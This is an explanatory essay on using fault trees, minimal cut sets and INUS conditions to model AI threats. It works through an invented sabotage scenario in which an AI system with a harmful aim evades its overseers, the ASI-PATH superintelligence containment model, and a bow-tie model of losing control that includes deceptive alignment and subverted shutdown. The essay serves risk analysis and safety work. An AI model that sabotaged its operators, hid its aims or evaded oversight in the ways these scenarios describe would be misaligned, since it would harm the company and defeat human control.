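# Fault trees, minimal cut sets and INUS conditions as formal models of AI threat decomposition

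## AI threat scenarios as combinations of prerequisites

An AI threat scenario is an account of how an AI system could cause serious harm, for instance by helping an amateur build a weapon or by sabotaging the company that runs it. Researchers often break such a scenario into prerequisites and test for them one at a time. These prerequisites may be capabilities (the system can write working malware), dispositions (it pursues an aim its developers did not intend) or circumstances (nobody checks its work). A threat decomposition lists the prerequisites and states how they combine. A condition belongs on the list if at least one version of the scenario needs it, but showing that the condition is absent rules out the whole scenario only if every version needs it.

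The reasons for breaking a threat scenario into prerequisites are mostly practical. The worst scenarios have not happened, so there is no accident record to count from, and nobody wants to stage one in full. An evaluator can, however, check whether a model completes a day-long programming task or hides mistakes from a supervisor. Such checks do not measure risk on their own. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, treats model capabilities as sources of risk and not as risks in themselves, because harm also depends on what malicious people do and how vulnerable their targets are. A higher benchmark score therefore does not convert directly into more expected harm, and a decomposition is an attempt to connect the two.

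Suppose evaluators correctly find that a system has no harmful aim of its own. This rules out sabotage only if every version of sabotage requires such an aim. But an employee with a grudge could instruct the system to do the damage, and then the system's own aims hardly matter. Whether the finding rules out sabotage therefore depends on how the aim combines with the other prerequisites, which the test did not examine.

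### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is *necessary* for an outcome when the outcome cannot occur without it, and *sufficient* when its presence guarantees the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of water and oxygen, which are both necessary for human life. Neither is sufficient, since many places have both but no people. Being an elephant, by contrast, is sufficient for having a trunk.

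The philosopher G. H. von Wright pointed out that necessary and sufficient conditions can be defined in terms of each other. B is a necessary condition of A when the absence of B is a sufficient condition of the absence of A. This form is useful for testing a threat, because calling a prerequisite necessary for sabotage means claiming that its absence, with nothing else changed, is enough to prevent the sabotage. That is a strong claim, and the prerequisite's appearance in a plausible threat scenario is not enough to support it.

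Ordinary "if" sentences can also be ambiguous between a reason why something is true and a reason for thinking that it is true. Another of the encyclopedia's examples is "If Lambert was present, it was a good seminar". Lambert's contributions may make any seminar good, in which case his attendance is the reason why this one was good. Or he may say little but have a knack for picking good seminars, in which case his attendance is only a reason for thinking that this one was good. AI evaluations invite the same confusion. A high score on a hacking test is a reason for thinking that a model can hack, but a cyberattack requires the ability, not the score. Prerequisites in a decomposition should be reasons why, and test scores, which are evidence about them, belong in a separate step of the argument.

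### Events and gates

Reliability engineers write such combinations down as fault trees. The *top event*, at the head of the tree, is the outcome they want to prevent. They work backwards from it, asking what could cause each event, until they reach *basic events*, which they do not break down further. *Gates* connect the levels. An AND gate's output occurs only if all of its inputs occur, and an OR gate's output occurs if at least one does.

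Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, an introduction for aircraft designers, gives a simple rule for choosing between the gates. An event that would by itself cause the next higher event goes under an OR gate. Otherwise, the analyst works out which conditions are necessary and sufficient for the higher event and joins them with an AND gate. In one of Boeing's examples, a failed antiskid unit, a slippery runway and a severe crosswind could together send a landing aircraft off the runway, so they go under an AND gate. Another example is a component with a safety monitor, which catches the component's failure and prevents disaster unless the monitor has also failed.

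The link to necessary and sufficient conditions is close but easy to overstate. Each input of an AND gate is necessary for that gate's output, and each input of an OR gate is sufficient for that gate's output. Neither relation has to carry through to the top of the tree. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual, use a miniature system in which D fails when A fails and either B or C fails too:

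D = A AND (B OR C)

Keeping A working is enough to protect D, but keeping B working is not, because C can fail instead. B still matters when A has failed and C has not, because D then depends on B alone.

Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that a fault tree treats each event as either occurring or not occurring, and that it includes only the faults the analyst judges realistic, not every possible cause of the top event. If an engineer concludes from a tree that the absence of some event rules out the top event, the conclusion holds only for the routes in the tree, not for routes that nobody thought of.

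### Where fault trees come from

Bell Telephone Laboratories developed fault tree analysis for Minuteman, a US nuclear missile, to help prevent a launch that nobody had ordered. Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs and dates their work to about 1961. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* (1963) gives 15 September 1962 as the date of the report that introduced fault trees, together with equations in Boolean algebra (the algebra of true and false). Under the plan, the missile's contractors were to calculate the probability of an inadvertent launch and find the failures that contributed too much to it. Its sample tree has three main branches: something wrongly starts the launch sequence; random failures produce the launch events without the sequence being started; or the sequence is wrongly entered partway through when failures have already produced the effects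 of the skipped steps.

Fault trees had their most public test in nuclear power, when the US government wanted to know how likely a serious reactor accident was. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that the risk had to be estimated rather than measured, because about 50 plants of the relevant type were running and none had yet had an accident that released significant radioactivity. Norman Rasmussen of MIT, who directed the study, proposed to calculate and add up the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures, as the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts. A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the methodology but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the Commission disavowed the executive summary. The Three Mile Island accident happened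 two months later and involved both a small loss of coolant and operator error, which the study had named as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short web history by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, observes that fault trees were good at uncovering unexpected weaknesses, but that realistic odds required data and imaginative engineers. Data on AI are even scarcer, which is a reason to get the logic of a scenario right before attaching numbers to it.

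The Lewis committee also recommended that the Commission use fault trees more widely, which led to the standard textbook, the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981). The handbook grew out of a course that more than 200 of the Commission's staff and contractors had taken since 1975. An early calculation for the Apollo programme had given an unacceptably low probability of bringing astronauts home from the moon. NASA then avoided such estimates, and returned to fault trees only after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Its 2002 manual updates the 1981 handbook.

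### Who now asks for models of AI threats

The demand for such models has moved from engineering into AI law. The European Union's AI Act places special obligations on providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may show compliance by other means. The European Commission was due to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026.

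The relevant part of the Code is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under Measure 2.2, companies that sign it develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. Under Measure 3.3, they build on those scenarios to model the risk, using "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods". The glossary describes systemic risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise, and notes that many people call this threat modelling. But it defines state of the art only as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Measure 3.3 gives no examples of modelling methods, whereas the neighbouring measure on model evaluations lists red-teaming, benchmarks, human uplift studies and several other methods, and the one on risk estimation gives sample formats for the estimate.

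California and New York have gone in a similar direction. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks, such as events that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for severe harms. Jackson and colleagues find that regulators have largely left the method open and that researchers have not settled on one. Fault trees are one candidate. Others include event trees, which trace the possible outcomes of an incident, and Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of each factor depends on others. There is no consensus on which method suits which kind of AI risk, and two groups that model the same scenario differently will struggle to compare their results.

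Jackson and colleagues also doubt that the classical methods transfer to AI without significant adaptation. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can largely specify in advance how their systems fail, whereas a general-purpose model works in open-ended settings and may fail in ways that nobody listed. This is a serious objection to treating a finished tree as complete, but a weaker objection to drawing one. Jackson and colleagues note that building a risk model is useful even before anyone quantifies it, because it exposes assumptions, gaps in the evidence and bottlenecks in the path to harm.

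### An invented example

An invented scenario, much simpler than any decomposition a company would rely on, illustrates the logic. The top event, T, is that an AI system sabotages work inside the company that runs it. Regulators consider this kind of event plausible enough that the Code's security measures cover sabotage by models. T has six basic events, each with a rough counterpart in the Code's list of risk sources.

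| Letter | Basic event | Kind | Nearest risk source in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | The system can carry out long tasks | Capability | Operating autonomously; long-horizon planning |
| A | It has a harmful aim of its own | Disposition | Misalignment with human intent |
| M | A person with access misdirects it | Circumstance | Number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors |
| S | It can act unnoticed | Capability | Evading human oversight |
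| W | It understands its situation | Capability | Self-reasoning, including knowing when it is under evaluation |
| D | Nobody effectively watches that work | Circumstance | Level of human oversight |

The Code supplies the ingredients but no rule for combining them. In the example the rule is:

T = K AND (A OR M) AND ((S AND W) OR D)

Sabotage requires a system that can carry out long tasks and a source of harmful intent, which may be the system itself or a person who misdirects it. The sabotage also has to get past the people in charge. This can happen if nobody is effectively watching, or if the system can act unnoticed and understands its situation well enough to know when and where to do so.

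Each of the six events either holds or does not, which makes 64 possible combinations, and T occurs in 15 of them. This count does not measure probability, because some combinations may be far likelier than others. T cannot occur without K, so a reliable finding that the system cannot carry out long tasks rules the scenario out. Five of the 15 combinations lack A, and in all five a person misdirects the system, so the evaluators who found no harmful aim have ruled out only some versions of the sabotage.

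This verdict is only as reliable as the formula. Someone might object that a single corrupted line of code can do great damage, and that inserting it doesn't require a long task. If that is right, K does not belong under an AND gate at the top of the tree, and its absence proves much less. Further testing for K would not answer this objection, because it concerns the structure of the scenario. Writing out the formula at least shows where the disagreement lies.

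Three fields have tools for working with such a formula. Reliability engineering uses fault tree analysis to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that produce T. In the philosophy of causation, J. L. Mackie's idea of an INUS condition explains how an event like A can matter to T without being necessary or sufficient for it. In the social sciences, Necessary Condition Analysis replaces a yes-or-no claim about K with one about levels, for example that sabotage of a given severity requires at least a given ability to carry out long tasks.

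## Drawing the fault tree for an AI scenario

The formula for the invented sabotage scenario was given, but in real work an analyst has to derive it, and a mistake near the top of the tree spoils everything beneath it. Stamatelatos and colleagues divide the job into eight steps. Before drawing any gates, the analyst settles the objective, the top event, the scope, the level of detail and the ground rules. The remaining three steps are to build the tree, evaluate it and interpret the result for the decision maker. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that a surprising number of analysts got the top event wrong because they never checked it with the decision maker.

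### Top event, boundary and time window

A small change in the top event can replace an OR gate with an AND gate. In an example from Stamatelatos and colleagues, water runs from a source through two valves to a tank. If the top event is that no water arrives, any one of three faults is enough (a dry source, or a blockage in either valve), so they go under an OR gate. If the top event is that water arrives when it should not, the source has to supply it and both valves have to let it through, so these conditions go under an AND gate. AI systems have a comparable pair of top events, "the system fails to do its job" and "the system does damage". These need different trees, and evidence about one may be of little use for the other.

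The analyst should also write down what counts as the top event. A cooling system might need two of its three pumps to run for 12 hours, so it fails if two pumps either stop early or never start. "Sabotage" needs an equally specific definition. A workable one is that, within a year of deployment, the AI system deliberately damages the company's code or data, on its own initiative or on someone's instructions, and nobody repairs the damage within a week. The thresholds are arbitrary, but two evaluators could at least agree on whether the event had happened.

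The analyst next sets the system's boundary. Here the company's staff and computers fall inside it, and a thief who runs a stolen copy elsewhere falls outside. The tree should include anything on the boundary, such as an outside firm that hosts the company's backups, and show the state the analyst assumes for it. A fault tree describes one version of a system, in one configuration, at one time. This is a greater limitation for AI than for pumps, because a company can give a model new tools in an afternoon. A tree for the version that evaluators tested may not fit the version that staff use a month later.

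### From immediate causes to gates

For each event, the analyst identifies the immediate causes before looking for root causes. If no water comes out of a tap, either the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it. The water company cutting off the supply is a more remote cause. Stamatelatos and colleagues call this "thinking small" and recommend it because long jumps skip causes. For example, an analyst who attributes sabotage directly to a misaligned model misses the possibility that an employee with a grudge caused it.

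In the invented scenario, sabotage succeeds if the system carries out the damaging work and the people in charge fail to stop it. Both have to happen, so they go under an AND gate. Asking the same question again at each level gives the rest of the tree:

- T: the system sabotages work inside the company (AND)
  - The system carries out damaging work (AND)
    - K: it can carry out long tasks
    - Something directs it towards harm (OR)
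      - A: it has a harmful aim of its own
      - M: a person with access misdirects it
  - Nobody stops it in time (OR)
    - D: nobody effectively watches that work
    - It gets past the people who watch (AND)
      - S: it can act unnoticed
      - W: it understands its situation

This is the same formula as before, but every gate now has a description. The No Gate-to-Gate Rule, one of the construction rules that Stamatelatos and colleagues give, forbids connecting one gate directly to another, because an analyst who cannot describe the event between them may not understand the system. Another, the Complete-the-Gate Rule, requires the analyst to define all of a gate's inputs before developing any of them. This rule is easy to break, because a team that studies misalignment will want to work out A in detail before asking what else could direct the system towards harm.

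Each box should state what the fault is and when it occurs. For example, "During ordinary work, the system can tell which of its actions a reviewer will see" is better than "Situational awareness", which is too vague. The box should be large enough to fit the full statement.

An analyst can check each component for three kinds of fault. A primary fault occurs under conditions the component was designed for, and a secondary fault occurs under conditions it was not designed for. In a command fault, the component works properly but receives the wrong order. If the AI system is the component, A is roughly a primary fault and M a command fault. The example has no secondary fault, such as a system wrecking the code because its setting is unlike anything in its training. The word "deliberately" in the top event excludes that case. A company concerned about damage from any cause would need to delete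 the word and add a branch for secondary faults.

Under the No Miracles Rule, the analyst has to assume that a component works normally if its normal working would pass the fault along. The analyst therefore cannot count on the system's program crashing before it does any harm. If normal working would block the fault, as a competent code review would, the tree needs an event that defeats it, which is why the example includes its lower half.

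### Where to stop

Stamatelatos and colleagues say that analysts more often put too much detail in a fault tree than too little. A valve has over a hundred parts, but hardly anyone has data on how often each part fails, so listing them all makes the tree larger and less meaningful. They recommend adding only as much detail as the data allow and the search for shared dependencies requires.

In a fault tree for an AI scenario, it is sensible to stop decomposing at events that somebody can test. K qualifies because evaluators can give the system long tasks and see how well it does. They could split K into planning, memory and error correction, but probably no test would isolate one from the others. The harmful aim A is a worse stopping point because a system with such an aim may hide it. Splitting A into more events does not necessarily help. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues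 describe doubted that current data justify more complex models, and warned of a false sense of accuracy.

Stamatelatos and colleagues tell analysts to leave out human errors of commission, meaning unforeseen actions, because the list would be almost endless. This advice works badly for a sabotage scenario, where unforeseen actions are most of the problem, whether a person or an AI system takes them. Analysts can partly avoid the endless list by including what any damaging action would require, instead of every such action.

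### Capabilities that both help and hinder

A tree with only AND and OR gates is *coherent*, or monotone, meaning that if a set of basic events produces the top event, adding another basic event cannot prevent it. A NOT gate can break this property. *Quantum Fault Trees and Minimal Cut Sets Identification* (2024) gives the example of a pump failure that cuts off fuel to a failing engine and so prevents an explosion. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, counts NOT gates and non-coherence among the challenges of the method.

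AI capabilities often both increase and reduce risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) points out that a model with offensive cyber skills can also strengthen defences. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) notes that enhancing human abilities might help people keep up with AI, but might also help them build unsafe AI.

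To see the damage this does, let C mean that a model can find flaws in software. An attack H succeeds if the attackers get to use that ability before the defenders do (X). It also succeeds if the attackers already know of a flaw (Y) that the defenders would have found and fixed with a capable model:

H = (C AND X) OR (Y AND NOT C)

If Y holds and X does not, the attack succeeds only when the model lacks the capability. An evaluator's report that the model lacks it is then bad news, although readers will probably find it reassuring.

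The usual repair is to split the capability by who uses it. "Attackers can find flaws" and "defenders cannot find flaws" both make the attack easier, so a tree that contains them as separate events is coherent again. But the release of a single model can change both at once, so the two events are not independent.

### ASI-PATH: six conditions and a catch-all

In 2017, Barrett and Baum applied fault trees to a far larger scenario in their model ASI-PATH. It concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their scenario, people build a "seed AI", which then produces ever more intelligent successors, a process they call takeoff. The top event is a major global catastrophe caused by the resulting superintelligence. Below it, an AND gate joins two branches, one in which the takeoff gives a superintelligence a decisive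 advantage over humanity and one in which the superintelligence acts unsafely. Each branch has three conditions, and all six must hold. The table lists the conditions and the tests they allow.

| Condition | What evaluators could test |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence through takeoff is possible | A success would prove it, but failed attempts would not disprove it |
| Someone creates a seed AI | Whether a given system qualifies, but not every project in the world |
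| Containment fails | Whether existing systems can escape, but not whether a superintelligence could |
| Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail | How a system behaves before takeoff, though its goals may change later |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | Whether weaker systems become more cooperative as they improve |
| The superintelligence is not deterred | Nothing directly |

Most of the available tests use systems much weaker than the one in the scenario. The last condition may be redundant. Barrett and Baum cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that nobody could deter a superintelligence with a decisive advantage. If he is right, the condition holds whenever the other branch does, so an analyst could delete it without changing the result.

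Below "someone creates a seed AI" is an OR gate with three inputs: AI of a novel design, a digital emulation of a whole human brain, and "other seed AI". Brain emulation requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital representation and running the simulation, so showing that any one of these steps is infeasible would rule it out. "Other seed AI" cannot be tested this way because the label does not describe anything. This catch-all makes the list complete by definition, but it also means that no series of tests can rule out every item. The tree has more catch-alls further down, including "other novel design" and "other AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as a human in all areas).

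Labelling the catch-all honestly is better than leaving it out, and does less harm than it might seem to. The six conditions sit under AND gates, so if containment were certain to hold, the tree would rule out a catastrophe from any kind of seed AI, including kinds nobody has thought of. This assumes that a catastrophe by an undescribed route would also require containment to fail, which is hard to check. The catch-all also covers only seed AI. Barrett and Baum make clear when they set the model's scope that it excludes catastrophes caused by an AI that never improves itself.

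Barrett and Baum also left some gates undecided. Developers might make an AI's goals safe through measures taken before launch or during takeoff, and Barrett and Baum were unsure whether either kind would be enough on its own, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?". Because the tree lists failures, AND means that disaster requires both kinds of measure to fail, so either one working is enough for safety. If the gate is OR, a single failure is enough for disaster, and safety needs both. There is a second undecided gate below this one, which makes four possible trees.

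Elsewhere the ambiguity looks accidental. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail *or* if containment of the superintelligence fails. Their next sentence restates this as a seed AI taking off *and* the resulting superintelligence escaping containment. Once takeoff limits have failed, perfect containment of the superintelligence prevents the overall containment failure only under the second version.

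### An election with no brackets

An even smaller slip can change which prerequisites are necessary. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, illustrate fault trees with an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. They string four branches together: AI generates convincing fakes (F) AND human overseers fail to detect them (U) OR AI-driven targeting delivers the disinformation to persuadable voters (V) OR a platform's algorithms amplify it (R). There are no brackets. By the usual convention, AND takes precedence over OR, which gives:

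(F AND U) OR V OR R

On this reading AI-generated fakes are not necessary, because targeting or amplification would be enough. But someone could just as well read the list as convincing fakes plus any one of three things that help them succeed:

F AND (U OR V OR R)

Now the fakes are necessary, so a reliable finding that a model cannot produce them rules out the campaign. Of the 16 possible combinations of the four events, the campaign succeeds in 13 on the first reading and 7 on the second.

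Neither reading is very plausible. The first lets targeting destabilise an election even if there is no disinformation to deliver, and the second lets well-targeted fakes succeed even if overseers catch them all. The intended tree may have been F AND U AND (V OR R), in which someone makes the fakes, nobody detects them, and they reach voters by one route or the other. That leaves 3 combinations, but adding brackets can't produce this tree, because it also changes an OR to an AND. The example is a brief illustration in a table, so it would be unfair to treat it as a major flaw in the paper, but it does show why it is useful to write the brackets.

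### A bow-tie model of losing control

A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree to an event tree. It shows the causes of a central event on the left, the consequences on the right, and barriers along the paths on both sides. A preprint from June 2026 quantifies a bow-tie diagram whose central event is humans losing control of an advanced AI by 2070. The six threats on the left are recursive self-improvement, power-seeking, deceptive alignment (the AI only appears to share human goals), irreversible lock-in of the wrong values, subverted shutdown, and malicious misuse. The six consequences on the right range from economic breakdown to human extinction. Every path has two or three barriers.

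The inputs come from expert surveys, papers and reports, not from tests of AI systems or barriers. For many barriers, the cited works contain no figure, and the preprint uses an inferred one. The model multiplies each threat's probability by the chance that all its barriers fail, then adds the six results. In 1,000 simulated draws from the input ranges, the median probability of losing control was 12.8%, and 90% of the estimates fell between 11.3% and 14.4%.

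That interval is far too narrow because the simulation draws every input independently, so high and low values tend to cancel out. When the modellers moved all six threat probabilities to the bottom or top of their ranges together, the result ran from about 8.2% to 17.9%. Some barriers also appear under several labels. "Scalable alignment techniques" protects against three of the threats, yet the model treats its failure in each place as an independent event.

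The tree's misuse branch also has a structural flaw, because it includes no step at which humans lose control. The threat in this branch is the "weaponization of aligned AI", which access controls and international governance may fail to prevent. A person who successfully turns an obedient AI into a weapon still controls it. At the most likely input values, this branch accounts for about a fifth of the total probability.

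The model's severity score is also unreliable, and it gives no reason to expect a mild outcome. The preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale if humans lose control, and treats this as a sign that barriers would limit the harm. But its formula has already multiplied the score by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the score is about 14, which exceeds the scale because the formula adds up six consequences.

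### Signs of a bad tree

Vague events are the easiest mistake to spot. An event needs rewriting if two people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether it had occurred. One event listed under two names is harder to notice. Stamatelatos and colleagues explain that under an AND gate this makes a single failure look like two, while under an OR gate the analysis counts it twice. In the sabotage example, acting unnoticed (S) and understanding the situation (W) look like separate requirements. If they turned out to be one ability that two teams had measured differently, a system that met one requirement would also meet the other.

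A fault tree doesn't show which branches are missing, so the analyst needs other ways to find them. One is to check whether the tree contains failures that have already happened. Another is to distrust very small probabilities. In the experience of Stamatelatos and colleagues, an analyst who arrives at a probability of one in a billion has generally missed more likely routes to the failure. Some routes involve no broken part, which is one reason Touzet and colleagues also list system-theoretic methods that look for unsafe interactions.

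No check will show that an AI fault tree is complete. Chin acknowledges that each of the paper's six pathways represents only one scenario for its risk. Jackson and colleagues report that there is no objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity, where attack catalogues are relatively mature. Their workshop concluded that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk. Such estimates can still help compare countermeasures or find the dominant routes to harm, but they are much less suitable for showing that a system is safe, because that requires an upper bound.

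An incomplete fault tree does not always give a lower bound on the risk, because the direction of the error depends on what is missing. If an input to an OR gate is left out, the tree lacks a route to harm and understates the risk. Leaving out an input to an AND gate removes a condition that harm requires, so the tree overstates the risk, as the misuse branch of the bow-tie model does.

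## Finding the minimal cut sets

The routes to a fault tree's top event are easier to check in a list than by tracing the gates. A *cut set* is any set of basic events that together produce the top event. The sabotage example has 15 cut sets, one for each combination in which T occurs, and most of them include events that make no difference. If a capable system (K) follows an employee's harmful instructions (M) while nobody watches (D), the damage happens whether or not the system has a harmful aim of its own (A). So {K, M, D, A} is a cut set, but A is unnecessary because {K, M, D} is already a cut set.

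A *minimal cut set* has no such extras. *Finding minimal cut sets in combined event- and fault tree systems* (Vatn, 2011) defines it as a cut set that stops being one if any event is removed. Because the tree is coherent, an analyst can build every other cut set by adding events to a minimal one. In the sabotage example, four minimal cut sets determine all 15 cut sets.

### Expanding the tree row by row

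Vesely and colleagues describe an early computer program, PREP, that could find minimal cut sets by brute force. It tested each event alone, then every pair, then every group of three, to see which produced the top event. This took too long when the trees and the sets were large. In 1972 Fussell and Vesely proposed a better algorithm, MOCUS ("method for obtaining cut sets"). Rauzy (2003), in *Toward an efficient implementation of the MOCUS algorithm*, describes it as the core of many fault-tree programs.

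MOCUS starts with a row containing only the top event and works downwards, replacing each gate with its inputs. It puts all the inputs of an AND gate in the same row, because the gate needs all of them. For an OR gate, it makes one copy of the row for each input, because any one of them is enough. It stops when only basic events are left.

To apply this to the sabotage tree, the events between T and the basic events need labels:

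- G1, the system carries out damaging work: K AND G2
- G2, something directs it towards harm: A OR M
- G3, nobody stops it in time: G4 OR D
- G4, it gets past the people who watch: S AND W

T itself is G1 AND G3. The expansion then takes five replacements:

| Gate just replaced | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | T | | | |
| T (AND) | G1, G3 | | | |
| G1 (AND) | K, G2, G3 | | | |
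| G2 (OR) | K, A, G3 | K, M, G3 | | |
| G3 (OR) | K, A, G4 | K, A, D | K, M, G4 | K, M, D |
| G4 (AND) | K, A, S, W | K, A, D | K, M, S, W | K, M, D |

The AND gates made rows longer and the OR gates added rows. The last line gives the minimal cut sets: {K, A, S, W}, {K, A, D}, {K, M, S, W} and {K, M, D}.

Some programs work upwards from the lowest gates instead. Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, note that this is often slower but also gives the minimal cut sets of every intermediate event. For "nobody stops it in time", the minimal cut sets are {D} and {S, W}, which are probably all a monitoring team needs.

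### Repeats and absorption

The rows in the table needed no further reduction because each basic event appears only once in the tree. When a basic event appears more than once, the analyst deletes repeats within each row, then deletes any row that contains all the events of another row. The second step is called *absorption*.

Suppose a colleague adds a third input to G3, the combination of nobody watching the work (D) and the company keeping no logs of it (L). The expansion now produces two extra rows, {K, A, D, L} and {K, M, D, L}. But {K, A, D} and {K, M, D} are already on the list, so absorption deletes both new rows and leaves the original four sets. L remains in the diagram but belongs to no minimal cut set, so under this tree's logic it makes no difference whether the company keeps logs.

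If the colleague replies that logs obviously matter, the tree is wrong. Someone who reads the logs might find and repair the damage within a week, so it would not meet the top event's definition of sabotage. The lack of a supervisor would no longer be enough on its own, so "D AND L" should replace D rather than appear alongside it. The shorter sets would then be {K, A, D, L} and {K, M, D, L}.

Absorption is mechanical but easy to get wrong by hand. In a worked example, Vatn arrives at nine sets, one of which is {B1, B2, B5}. Four of the others contain all three of these events and should be deleted, but Vatn deletes only two, so the final list has seven sets instead of five.

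Deleting repeats can expose a weakness that is hard to see in the diagram. Ruijters and Stoelinga use the example of a computer with two processors, which keeps running if one of them fails. Both processors depend on the same power supply, so its failure appears in the tree twice, once under each processor. The expansion therefore gives a row that lists the power failure twice, and deleting the repeat shows that this one failure is enough to stop both processors. This works only if both branches use the same name for the power supply. A company that runs two AI monitors from one cloud account could easily list that account under two names and miss the shared weakness.

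### Reading the list

Each minimal cut set is one complete version of the threat:

- {K, A, D}: a capable system with a harmful aim does the damage where nobody is watching.
- {K, M, D}: someone misdirects a capable system where nobody is watching.
- {K, A, S, W}: a capable system with a harmful aim gets past the people who watch it.
- {K, M, S, W}: someone misdirects a capable system, and it gets past the people who watch it.

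Evaluators who associate evading oversight with misaligned systems may never test whether an obedient system would do it on request.

Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend checking a tree by asking whether each of its shortest minimal cut sets would really lead to the top event. {K, A, D} does not quite pass, because a system that can read the company's code but not change it cannot damage it, however capable and hostile the system is. The analyst should either add permission to make changes as a seventh basic event or record it as an assumption.

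K is a necessary event, so it appears in all four sets. A appears in only two, each of which also requires other events, so A is an INUS condition. To rule out all four sets without relying on K, evaluators would have to show that several events are all absent. The smallest such groups of events are the minimal path sets.

Comparing lists of minimal cut sets also shows whether two trees differ in logic. Andrews and Lunt point out in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* that different engineers will probably draw different trees for the same failure, but trees with the same logic have the same minimal cut sets. In the election example from Touzet and colleagues, the usual reading of the unbracketed formula gives {F, U}, {V} and {R}, while the reading that makes AI-generated fakes necessary gives {F, U}, {F, V} and {F, R}. The first list also makes the flaw in the usual reading easy to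 spot, because it includes {V}, which means that targeting persuadable voters would be sufficient by itself.

Short sets deserve attention first because they need the fewest things to go wrong. Vesely and colleagues illustrate this with components that each fail with a probability of about one in a thousand. If the failures are independent, a set of two has a probability of about one in a million, and a set of three about one in a billion. One of their examples, a tank that may burst if its pump runs too long, has five minimal cut sets. Two contain a single event, either a relay that fails to cut the pump's power or a defect in the tank itself. The other three each pair a failed pressure switch with another fault. With the failure rates they assume, the relay accounts for 86% of the probability of a rupture, the tank defect for 14%, and the pairs for almost none.

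The size of a cut set is a weaker guide for AI threats, because the prerequisites need not be rare. If evaluators have already shown that the system can carry out long tasks, requiring K offers no protection, and {K, A, D} is effectively a set of two. If the company also admits that nobody watches the work, A or M alone completes a set, and S and W no longer matter, although they are in half of the sets on the list.

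### When the list gets too long

The sabotage tree has four minimal cut sets because there are two possible sources of harmful intent and two ways to avoid being stopped. If an attack has *n* necessary stages and two separate ways to complete each one, the tree is an AND gate over *n* OR gates and has 2ⁿ minimal cut sets. Ten stages give 1,024 sets, and twenty give more than a million. Gates that require some number of their inputs also add sets quickly. For example, a gate that requires any five of ten inputs has 252. Vesely and colleagues mention a tree with 299 basic events that had over 64 million cut sets.

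One remedy is to drop sets above a certain size. Analysts in the Reactor Safety Study kept only sets of one or two events when they calculated probabilities from independent failures. According to Vesely and colleagues, the drawback is that nobody can tell the total probability of the discarded sets, although Stamatelatos and colleagues report that newer software can bound the error. A further problem for AI threats is that a cut-off at three events would delete {K, A, S, W} and {K, M, S, W} from the sabotage list. Those are the sets in which the system evades the people watching it, so S and W would no longer appear in the analysis.

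A *binary decision diagram* avoids the list. It is a chart of yes-or-no questions about the basic events, in a fixed order, and it saves space by merging paths that have the same questions left to settle. For the sabotage tree, the chart could work like this:

1. Does K hold? If not, T does not occur. If so, go to A.
2. Does A hold? If so, go straight to D. If not, go to M.
3. Does M hold? If not, T does not occur. If so, go to D.
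4. Does D hold? If so, T occurs. If not, go to S.
5. Does S hold? If not, T does not occur. If so, go to W.
6. Does W hold? If so, T occurs. If not, it does not.

The paths through A and M meet at D because once there is a source of harmful intent, it no longer matters which. Six questions cover all 64 combinations.

The reduction is much larger for the attack with twenty stages. If both options for each stage are placed together in the chart, 40 questions represent more than a million minimal cut sets. If the first options for all twenty stages are placed before any of the second options, the chart needs a separate path for every combination of stages still open, and it grows to over two million questions. Ruijters and Stoelinga explain that even checking whether a given order is the best one is an NP-complete problem, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in every case. They add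 that in practice these diagrams are usually faster than expanding the formula.

Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest using both methods. The diagram gives the exact probability of the top event, because no two of its paths can hold at once, while minimal cut sets are easier for people to inspect. For most AI threat trees, the choice is not yet urgent. For example, the left-hand side of the bow-tie model of losing control has only six minimal cut sets, each made up of one threat and the failure of all its barriers.

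### Timing, likelihood and missing routes

A minimal cut set doesn't specify when its events occur. Suppose an employee misdirects the system in March, a supervisor stops it, and monitoring lapses in October. K, M and D have all occurred within the year, but there has been no sabotage. An AND gate requires its inputs to hold at the same time, so D should read "nobody effectively watches the work while the system does the damage". Stamatelatos and colleagues word the events in a fuel explosion this way: a leak occurs, the leak is large enough to explode given that it has occurred, and the fuel ignites given a leak of that size. When the outcome depends on the order of events, the analyst can use a PRIORITY AND gate, whose output occurs only if the inputs occur in a stated sequence. This would suit a system that has to learn how its reviewers work before it does any damage.

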